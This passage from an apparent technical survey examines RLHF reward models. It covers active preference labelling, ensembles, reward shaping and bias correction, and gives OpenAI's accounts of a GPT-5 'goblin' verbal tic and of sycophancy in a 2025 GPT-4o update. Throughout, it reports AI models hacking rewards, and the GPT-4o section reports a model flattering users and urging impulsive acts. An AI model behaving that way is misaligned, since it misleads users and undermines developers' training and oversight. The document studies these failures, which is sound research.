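If people can label only a few pairs in each round, the choice of pairs matters. The full RLTHF method, starting from GPT-4o's labels, raised accuracy on the dialogue data from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the dataset. That is about 9,700 labels instead of 161,000, which would cost about $12,600 instead of $209,000 at Banerjee and colleagues' price of $1.30 each. A policy trained with DPO on the resulting data beat the starting policy in 58.1% of comparisons, against 55.7% with all the human labels and 52.5% with human labels for the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The real saving may be smaller, because the cleaned labels already contained information from the full human dataset.

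Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that people should label pairs whose winner is still in doubt, which aren't always the pairs with the most uncertain scores. Suppose one pair's score gap plausibly lies between 1 and 5, and another's between −0.5 and 0.7. The first range is wider, but the same answer wins throughout it. The second includes zero, so a human label could settle which answer is better. In tests on real preference data, this rule needed fewer labels than existing methods.

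Like Asghari and colleagues' method, this rule can miss mistakes that the reward model makes confidently. *CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) aims to catch such mistakes. The model's most frequent answer to a problem is treated as correct. An outside labeller then checks the problems on which the model's answers vary most, along with some on which they agree, selected for being least like problems the labeller has already confirmed. In one set of runs on school maths, accuracy rose from 23.5% to 43.6% over four rounds, compared with 34.6% when the labeller checked random pairs. Part of the gain came from extra machine-labelled problems. Consistency is also easier to measure in maths than in conversation.

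The same paper includes a theorem about mixing the two kinds of label. Under its assumptions, a machine label that is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ is worth $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ of a correct one. At an error rate of 28%, that is about a fifth. The theorem assumes random errors, though, so it doesn't apply to a shared bias such as the one towards quotations.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) got its best results from pairs of answers that probably differ widely in quality. Thirty models answered each prompt, and the method picked two answers for an LLM judge to compare. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs produced better policies than 60,000 random ones. Choosing the most uncertain pairs gave an average gain of 1.6 points on four benchmarks, compared with 4.6 for random pairs. Reward models needed more data, about 40,000 pairs, to match training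 on the full original dataset.

Much of that saving may have little to do with the quality of the judge's labels. The best DPO results in the study came from a method that used no judge and always labelled a 32-billion-parameter model's answer as better than a 0.6-billion-parameter model's. This raised the policy's average by 13.7 points, but a reward model trained on the same pairs gained only 10.0 points on its own benchmark, compared with 27.8 from random pairs labelled by the judge. Obvious contrasts can therefore train a policy without a judge, but a reward model needs more varied comparisons.

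A policy's own answers usually differ less from one another than answers from thirty models do, so selecting pairs carefully may help little. *Random Is Hard to Beat* tested a method that picks the prompts on which the policy is least certain, then the pairs with the widest gap in implicit reward. It found no consistent improvement in win rate over random selection, and each cycle of labelling and training took about 20 times as long. The method did prevent some collapses. With one small model, random selection lowered scores on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points, with large differences between runs, while the selective method did not lower them.

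Asghari and colleagues report that earlier work reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five, well below their own reduction. Their examples help explain how selecting pairs can save labels. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, their reward model's predictions varied most on the pair "positive" and "Neutral." They varied least on "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", a pair whose label would add almost no information.

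Random selection can still catch reward hacking that uncertainty-based selection misses. Once a policy has learned to exploit a mistake in the reward model, the exploit often appears in many of its answers, so a random sample will probably include it even when the reward model's uncertainty about those answers is low. A developer who selects most pairs by uncertainty could therefore choose some of each round's pairs at random.

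## Making the reward model harder to exploit

New human labels can correct a reward model between rounds of training, but within a round the policy trains against whatever mistakes remain. Developers can make those mistakes harder to exploit by combining several reward models, limiting how much a high score counts, or removing a known bias. Most tests of these methods used scores in reinforcement learning or best-of-n rather than labels stored in a dataset, and the results don't always apply to such labels.

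### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task. If its reward models make different mistakes, an answer that one of them overrates should get an ordinary score from the others. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ that $k$ reward models give an answer:

$$\text{mean: } \bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i \qquad \text{worst case: } \min_i r_i \qquad \text{uncertainty-weighted: } \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$$

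The last rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement, and $\lambda$ sets its size. The table applies the rules to three invented answers, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.2, 2.0, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 6.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.58 |
| Bad, overrated by all three | 3.1, 3.0, 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.00 |

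Under the mean, one very high score puts the second answer ahead of the good one. The other two rules correct this, but none of the three rules catches the third answer, because the models give it similar scores.

The worst-case rule also needs scores on a common scale, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't provide. A reward model could add 5 points to every answer to a prompt and fit the comparisons equally well, but its score would then rarely be the lowest. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small training penalty that keeps the two scores in each pair centred on zero.

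Coste and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models, trained on the same labels with different random seeds. The seed changed only the scoring layer's initial weights and the order of the training examples. A gold reward model supplied the labels and scored the results, as in OpenAI's simulation.

With best-of-n and reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, the gain was up to about 75%. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimisation even with 12,500 answers per prompt, but averaging the ensemble's scores did lead to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

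Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. The two cautious rules reduced it but didn't stop it until the team added a KL penalty of 0.01, which barely reduced quality. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as strong. With noisy labels, the variance among the five scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only by about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted rule. The policy trained on the mean was apparently moving towards answers that only some of the reward models overrated.

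Four reward models did about as well as five, and three did noticeably worse. The benefit of using several reward models added to the gains from larger reward models and more data.

### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google got less encouraging results with human labels. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each copy, for a total of 25 per task and model size. This let them compare ensembles whose members all came from one pretraining run with ensembles whose members came from five different runs.

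The 25 largest reward models for Reddit summaries had similar accuracy on ordinary test pairs, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one only 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run, and 40% if they didn't. Reward models with a common pretraining run evidently share some errors, which averaging their scores can't remove.

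The table shows how often the selected answer beat one from the starting policy, using the mean score for the ensembles.

| Reward model | Summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five from one pretraining run | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five from separate pretraining runs | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same human comparisons, so it may make some of the same mistakes as the ensemble. Google's PaLM 2, a more independent judge, also rated both kinds of ensemble above single reward models, but on dialogue its ratings did not differ significantly between the two kinds.

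Reinforcement learning was a harder test for the ensembles. The next table gives the larger T5's average score for dialogue policies trained against the smallest reward models, again using the mean.

| KL penalty | Single | One pretraining run | Separate pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Halving the penalty lowered the score in every column. Separate pretraining made the drop much smaller but didn't prevent it. Evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more reward hacking than evaluation with the larger T5, so a judge trained on the same comparisons as the reward model can make reward hacking look less severe than it is.

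The team also found that about 8% of answers in the dialogue data were lists, among both preferred and rejected answers. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble of separately pretrained reward models, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the original post. Policies trained for factual consistency instead moved towards short summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

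A heavily optimised policy writes answers that are far from the reward models' training data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement within an ensemble is informative about borderline answers but can be misleadingly low on answers this far from the training data, because all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

This may also explain why Coste and colleagues' results were much better, even though their reward models all shared a pretraining run. They added mistakes to the labels by flipping some at random, whereas human labels also contain shared biases that every reward model can learn.

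Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, have since given this a mathematical form. Write each reward model's score as the true reward $r^*$, plus an error $b$ that all the models share, plus an error $e_i$ of its own that averages zero. The mean of $n$ scores is then

$$r^* + b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

The last term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so going from 5 reward models to 20 halves it, but the shared error $b$ stays the same. As $n$ grows, the true reward of the ideal policy therefore approaches what training on $r^* + b$ would give.

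The theorem guarantees less for practical ensembles than its $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate suggests, because it builds on a bound with a constant that can be as large as $e^{2s/\beta}/\beta$, where $s$ is the largest possible score. With $s = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is nearly 5 billion. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments on ensembles.

Neither team used an ensemble to label a stored dataset. Their best-of-n results come closest, because best-of-n and pairwise labelling both depend only on which answer ranks highest. Suppose five reward models each mislabel 28% of pairs. If their errors are independent, a majority vote mislabels about 14%. If they all make the same errors, the vote still mislabels 28%. A real ensemble's error rate will fall somewhere between.

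One advantage of stored labels is that a developer can discard any pair on which the reward models disagree, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer it writes. But if the reward models share a bias towards lists, their labels would be confident and unanimous, and the filter would keep those pairs.

### Limiting what a high score is worth

A Bradley-Terry score has no upper limit, so training can keep rewarding a policy for raising it. If an answer's lead over a reference answer grows from 0 to 2 points, its predicted chance of being preferred rises from 50% to 88%. If the lead grows from 8 to 10, the chance barely rises, from 99.97% to 99.995%. PPO on the raw score rewards both improvements equally, even though very high scores are the most likely to be wrong.

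Reward shaping changes the score before reinforcement learning uses it and leaves the reward model alone. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a version called Preference As Reward. It compares the policy's answer with $M$ reference answers to the same prompt:

$$r_{\mathrm{RL}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}}^{m}\big)$$

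Here $r$ is the score of the policy's answer and $r_{\mathrm{ref}}^{m}$ is the score of the $m$-th reference answer. The result is the probability, according to the reward model, that people would prefer the policy's answer, averaged over the reference answers, so it always lies between 0 and 1. The formula is steepest when the two scores are equal, which is roughly where training starts. Once the policy's answer leads by 6 points, a further small gain in its score raises the result only about a hundredth as much as it would have at the start.

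Shaping matters most for rare answers with extreme scores. Suppose a policy can either improve every answer by half a point or, 1% of the time, write nonsense that the reward model overrates by 50 points. Either option raises the average raw score by 0.5. With a single reference answer that initially scores the same as the policy's answers, Preference As Reward adds 0.12 for the general improvement and only 0.005 for the nonsense.

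Fu and colleagues also argue that large rewards destabilise PPO's value function, which has to predict them. Poor predictions then lead to erratic policy updates.

They tested the method with PPO on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. The table gives length-controlled win rates against the starting policy on AlpacaEval 2, with DeepSeek-V3 as judge. "Best checkpoint" means the saved version with the highest win rate on separate test prompts.

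| Method | After one pass through the data | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Score clipped to a running range | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Five reward models with averaged weights | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Score rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Preference As Reward | 70.8% | 69.4% |

With ordinary PPO, the policy became good and then collapsed. Preference As Reward kept the policy good, but Fu and colleagues acknowledge that its best checkpoint was no better than ordinary PPO's. A developer who tests checkpoints often and stops in time could therefore do just as well with ordinary PPO. Preference As Reward makes stopping at the right moment much less critical, which helps because developers cannot tell from a rising proxy score that the policy is about to collapse.

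Preference As Reward's lead over the best alternative is also smaller than the 5 or more percentage points stated in the abstract. In the results, it is 3.8 points with length control and 4.4 without. The advantage was clearer when training continued for a second pass, as Preference As Reward kept its win rate while simple rescaling and weight averaging did not. One reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten.

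Bounding the reward can't make the reward model's predictions accurate. Across the shaping methods, the predicted preference tracked DeepSeek-V3's verdicts up to about 80% but was unreliable above that. An 80% preference corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points, where the formula still has almost two-thirds of its maximum slope. Training therefore still rewards the policy for moving into the unreliable range, though each further point of lead adds less.

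The benefit of reward shaping may also depend on the algorithm. Fu and colleagues repeated the test with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which has no value function and instead samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each by how it compares with the others. They saw no reward hacking in this setting, even with raw scores, and shaping helped only slightly.

All of these tests used live scores, and the result doesn't carry over to ordinary stored labels. Preference As Reward never changes the order of two answers to the same prompt, so the higher-scoring answer stays the chosen one and DPO receives the same data. Best-of-n also selects the same answer. Shaping could matter for methods that store the size of the gap, such as NVIDIA's RPO. Two shaped scores can't differ by more than 1, so RPO's target preference could never exceed 73%. None of these studies tested whether that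 would help.

### Removing a known bias

If a developer knows that a reward model favours long answers, they can subtract a length penalty from the reward, as the Storm-7B team did. *Reward Bias Substitution* shows how this can replace one bias with another. Unwanted features are often correlated, so when one no longer raises the reward, the policy may exploit another instead.

The main experiment trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO against a Skywork-Reward-V2 reward model. The length penalty was 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four training runs at each setting. The table compares the runs with penalties of 0 and 8.

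| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended factual questions) | 56% | 41% |

The third measure is the chance that a correct answer comes with higher stated confidence than an incorrect one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence predicts correctness no better than chance. Reinforcement learning without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the change.

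Neither accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, nor the rate at which the model gave in to a user's disagreement changed by a statistically significant amount. A length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models tend to score unhedged answers well, which would explain the rise in confidence. The cause of the 15-point fall in accuracy is less clear. Overconfidence may have contributed, but so may having less room to work towards an answer, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

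### Why a test set can't reveal the substitution

Developers usually check a correction to a reward model on a fixed set of answers, for example by confirming that scores no longer rise with length. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no measurement on such a set can show whether the correction will help, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in it.

A small model shows why. Suppose the reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, and that each has a variance of 1 in the starting policy's answers. If the developer removes length from the reward, the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective changes by

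$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_c}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\rho_q}{\beta}$$

where $\rho_c$ and $\rho_q$ are the correlations of length with confidence and with quality in the starting policy's answers. With $\beta = 1$, the same correction can have any of these results:

| $\rho_c$ | $\rho_q$ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
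| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a new bias |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test set can't distinguish the four cases, because the correlations that matter are properties of the policy and the test set is identical in each case. Comparing policies trained with and without the correction distinguishes them, but only for features the developer thinks to measure. The paper recommends measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), using two different starting policies.

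Published length corrections have also been tested under conditions that differ from their use. One method fits a smooth curve to reward as a function of length, then subtracts it from the reward. Across five reward models, this cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037. But that correlation was calculated across answers to different prompts, while best-of-n chooses among answers to the same prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before.

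The effects on quality were mixed. When these reward models selected answers by best-of-n, the length-controlled win rate fell in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy on school maths fell by 3.6 points in one case. A different method, which removes a bias from the reward model's internal representation, improved results for four of the five reward models. Removing a known bias can therefore work, but a test that no longer detects the bias isn't enough to show that it has worked.

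The paper also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases. In five, including the two whose methods it retested, the policy's true quality fell in at least one setting. Another 12 reported better policies but didn't check enough other features to rule out a new bias, and the remaining 13 didn't measure the effect on a policy's true quality. Most of the works therefore don't provide enough evidence to tell whether their corrections succeed or fail.

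A length penalty could favour flattering replies, so flattery is worth checking. In 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjustment for the model and prompt. The GRPO experiment found no shift towards flattery, so this side effect is not inevitable.

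These experiments used live scores and best-of-n, and none trained a policy on corrected labels from a stored dataset. In theory, DPO should have similar side effects, because its exact solution with Park and colleagues' length penalty matches the correction that raised confidence under GRPO. In practice, DPO on a fixed set of pairs may not reach that solution. According to the paper, the limits of test sets should also apply to corrected labels, but it gives no separate proof.

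Zhao and colleagues' length-corrected labels produced a better DPO policy, so this kind of correction can help with stored data. A developer can also count how often the more confident answer wins before and after correcting the labels. Even if that share doesn't change, the trained policy may still become more confident, which the developer can only find out by training it and measuring how confident its answers are.

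## Two incidents at OpenAI: creature words in GPT-5 models and flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI has published accounts of two incidents in which training rewards gave ChatGPT unwanted habits. Models in the GPT-5 series began putting goblins and other creatures into their metaphors, and a 2025 update to GPT-4o made it flatter users and encourage impulsive decisions. Most research on reward errors relies on small models and simulated judges, so these two cases from a product with hundreds of millions of users are useful, even though neither was an experiment.

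### A reward for a playful style

The first signs of the problem came after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, but neither rise looked especially alarming at the time.

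Creature words became much more common with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* mentions users who complained of seeing "goblin" in "almost every conversation". OpenAI investigated again and found that the mentions clustered in "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could pick in ChatGPT. OpenAI had used a system prompt (instructions that the developer places before the conversation) to ask the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor in this setting. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

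The habit was milder in other informal personalities. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives figures from OpenAI's chart comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2. Mentions rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly, and fell under Efficient and Professional.

The system prompt explains only part of this, because it included an instruction to use playful language but none to mention goblins. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, Codex compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers that contained neither word. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

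That percentage is a share of datasets, not answers, and OpenAI doesn't give the size of the bonus. The bonus needn't have been large, because in the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective with $\beta = 0.1$, an extra 0.1 of reward makes an answer 2.7 times as likely relative to the others.

### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but it found that mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if the rate with the prompt rose from 10 to 40 mentions per thousand answers, a rate of 0.1 without the prompt would have risen to about 0.4. The same network produces both kinds of answer, so an update that makes goblins more likely with the prompt can also make them more likely without it.

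OpenAI also describes a loop that runs through the training data:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a verbal tic.
3. The tic becomes more common in the answers that the model writes during training.
4. OpenAI uses some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model that learns from them produces the tic even more readily.

In this incident, the policy's answers went back into training as examples to imitate. Storm-7B's answers grew longer through a similar loop, but they went back into training as labelled pairs.

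A hypothetical example shows why the fourth step matters. Suppose a model uses a creature metaphor in 1 of every 1,000 answers, and reinforcement learning triples that rate to 3. If developers fine-tune the next model only on text with the original rate, it also starts at 1 and ends at 3. If half of its examples come from the previous model instead, it starts at 2 and ends at 6, and the model after that starts at 3.5 and ends at 10.5. Removing the reward at that point would stop the growth, but the starting rate would still be well above the original.

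OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had.

This fits the recycled-data explanation, but the Nerdy reward could also have produced some of the increase directly if it was still used to train GPT-5.5. Although the model launched without the Nerdy personality, its training had started before OpenAI found the cause, and the company doesn't say whether that training included the reward.

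### The fixes and the open questions

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned creatures less often. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered out data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so it added an instruction to Codex never to mention such creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. PC Gamer called this a "band aid solution". That is fair for GPT-5.5, but the changes to the reward and the data address the cause in later models.

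OpenAI mentions only a "reward signal" and doesn't say what kind of model produced it. The signal could have come from a reward model trained on comparisons, an LLM judge with a description of the personality, or something else. The kind of model affects how OpenAI could have fixed the problem, because only an LLM judge has instructions to rewrite.

An LLM judge could have had this kind of side effect. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 desirable values. Their request didn't mention flattery, but the rubric for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". The team then trained a small Llama model using rubrics that emphasised each value and, separately, rubrics that suppressed it. Models trained to emphasise a value wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time,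 compared with 36.9% for models trained to suppress one. The gap was modest, and the team had picked values that were likely to show one, but it appeared for all 20.

The explanation of how the habit spread is also an inference. OpenAI saw the two rates rise together and found creature words in the fine-tuning data. It doesn't report training the same model without the Nerdy reward or without the recycled answers, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed. Something else in training might also have raised both rates. OpenAI says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1, and it doesn't explain why the reward favoured creature words.

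### Recycled answers without a telltale word

A text search finds every use of the word "goblin". The essay *The goblins are the paperclips*, on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI noticed the problem only because it took the form of a single noun, and that most such errors would be harder to see. The essay's claim that these hidden errors are much more common than the visible ones is a guess, but there is experimental evidence that recycled answers can pass on a trait that no filter easily finds.

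*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model OLMo 3 7B on multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, and measured how often it switched to a wrong answer when the user objected. It switched 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO.

Only 11 examples in the DPO data involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed a model giving in wrongly, so the data looked harmless. But in nearly half of the 260,000 pairs, the chosen answer came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. When Blank and colleagues tested both models, the larger one gave in 22.5 times as often.

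Their explanation comes from the DPO loss. If one model $C$ writes every chosen answer and another model $R$ writes every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is

$$r(y) = \ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

where $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ are the two models' probabilities of writing answer $y$. The policy therefore learns whatever distinguishes $C$ from $R$, including habits that have nothing to do with quality. Blank and colleagues approximate the pressure towards giving in by the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates, which is about 3.1 for this pair. Across 15 policies trained on different pairs of models, that number accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the policy gave in. Training on the Qwen pairs alone raised the rate to 35%. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels lowered it to 0.6%.

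Blank and colleagues filtered out up to 60,000 pairs that a usually reliable method had traced to the behaviour, but this had little effect, apparently because each pair carried a tiny part of the signal. This is worrying for anyone relying on a filter for creature words, which would remove words like "goblin" but leave any less obvious traits that the same reward had encouraged.

Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase. The loop that OpenAI describes uses this kind of fine-tuning, so the habit might have spread faster if the company had also reused the answers in preference pairs, which it mentions as another possible route. Pairing a large model with a small one gave the best DPO results in the ActiveUltraFeedback experiments, so a developer could adopt the method for those results and also get this side effect.

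Reward models may add to the problem by favouring text in a familiar style. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured how typical each answer was of each of ten language models, relative to the others. All five reward models they tested scored some models' styles slightly higher or lower. The correlations between style and score averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but some reached 0.2 to 0.4.

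### The GPT-4o update

The flattery incident came first. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Answers written during training have no such ratings, so a model presumably had to predict them, but OpenAI doesn't describe that model.

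OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy down, and that users' ratings probably added to the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In a hypothetical case, if the original rewards took 0.4 points off a flattering answer and two changes each added 0.3, either change alone would leave a penalty of 0.1. Both together would produce a bonus of 0.2, and training would start to encourage flattery.

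An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Users can click to reward praise straight away, but they may not learn for weeks that the advice was bad, and by then they are unlikely to change the rating. The software developer Simon Willison had criticised that statement as "relatively thin", and welcomed OpenAI's second statement as much more thorough (Willison, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's). According to the commentary *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who had worked on InstructGPT, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

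### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI checked the update in four ways before release.

| Check | What it covered | Why it didn't stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality | Results looked good, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy |
| Expert spot checks | Testers' own conversations with the model | Some testers felt that it was slightly off, but nobody named sycophancy |
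| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | Flattery of ordinary users was largely outside their scope |
| A/B tests | Ratings, side-by-side choices and usage among a small group of users | The users seemed to like the model |

OpenAI was already researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that research part of its release process. A more basic weakness was that the A/B tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used, so a model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well on both the tests and the reward.

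The only warning came from the expert testers. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good quantitative results and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". By Sunday, April 27, early usage had revealed a problem. The company changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

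OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the metrics look good. It also promised an optional early testing phase for users, more weight on spot checks, better A/B tests, and release notes that list known limitations. In its first statement, OpenAI had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several default personalities. The choice of personalities was partly meant as a remedy for flattery, but one later option, Nerdy, led to the use of "goblin" and other creature words in GPT-5 models.

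### Do reward models favour agreement?

Research on other companies' reward models suggests that GPT-4o's problem was not unusual. Fein and colleagues tested five open reward models on questions that each model could already judge correctly, and added a suggested answer from the user. The table shows how often each model favoured the user's suggestion.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
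|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Ai2's reward model, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| OpenAssistant's DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

An ideal reward model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. Ai2's model came closest to the ideal when the user was right, but it also changed more than half of its correct judgements when the user was wrong. A developer who used it to label pairs would get many wrong labels on prompts like these, all favouring the user's view.

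The team reduced the reward model's biases about length and expressions of uncertainty by removing a single direction from its internal representation. The same method couldn't reduce harmful agreement without also reducing helpful agreement or causing other problems.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such a bias reaches the policy. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let $p$ be the starting policy's chance of agreeing. With $\beta$ as the strength of the KL penalty, the exact solution changes that chance by

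$$\Delta = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting policy's agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the average over its correcting ones. Agreement becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ is larger. If every agreeing answer gets 0.1 points more than every correction and $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that agreed 20% of the time ends up agreeing about 40% of the time. One that agreed only 1% of the time rises to less than 3%, so a model that is sure of its facts has some protection.

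Because of the exponential, a few agreeing answers with extreme scores can make $m_1$ larger even when corrections score better on average.

To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took a set of prompts containing a user's mistake and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As $n$ grew, best-of-n chose sycophantic answers more often on those prompts and less often on the others. A developer can therefore use the score gap to predict whether more optimisation will increase or reduce sycophancy on a given prompt.

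The paper also derives the smallest correction that would prevent an increase, which is to subtract $\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$ from the score of every agreeing answer to such a prompt, or 0.1 points in the example above. Shapira and colleagues didn't test this correction in training. Using it would require a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes as well.

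Whether people generally prefer to hear that they are right is less clear. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three sets of human comparisons and measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's dialogue data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right, so the labellers had good reason for it.

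These results don't contradict the tests of reward models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model may still learn to associate agreement itself with reward if users are mostly right in the training data.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that agreement bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the answer that shares it. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings and Chatbot Arena's votes both come from the people who wrote the prompts. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference in favour of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with −2.3 in Community Alignment. That fits the conjecture, but the datasets differ in many other ways, and nobody has yet tested it by training matching reward models on labels from prompt writers and labels from other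 people.

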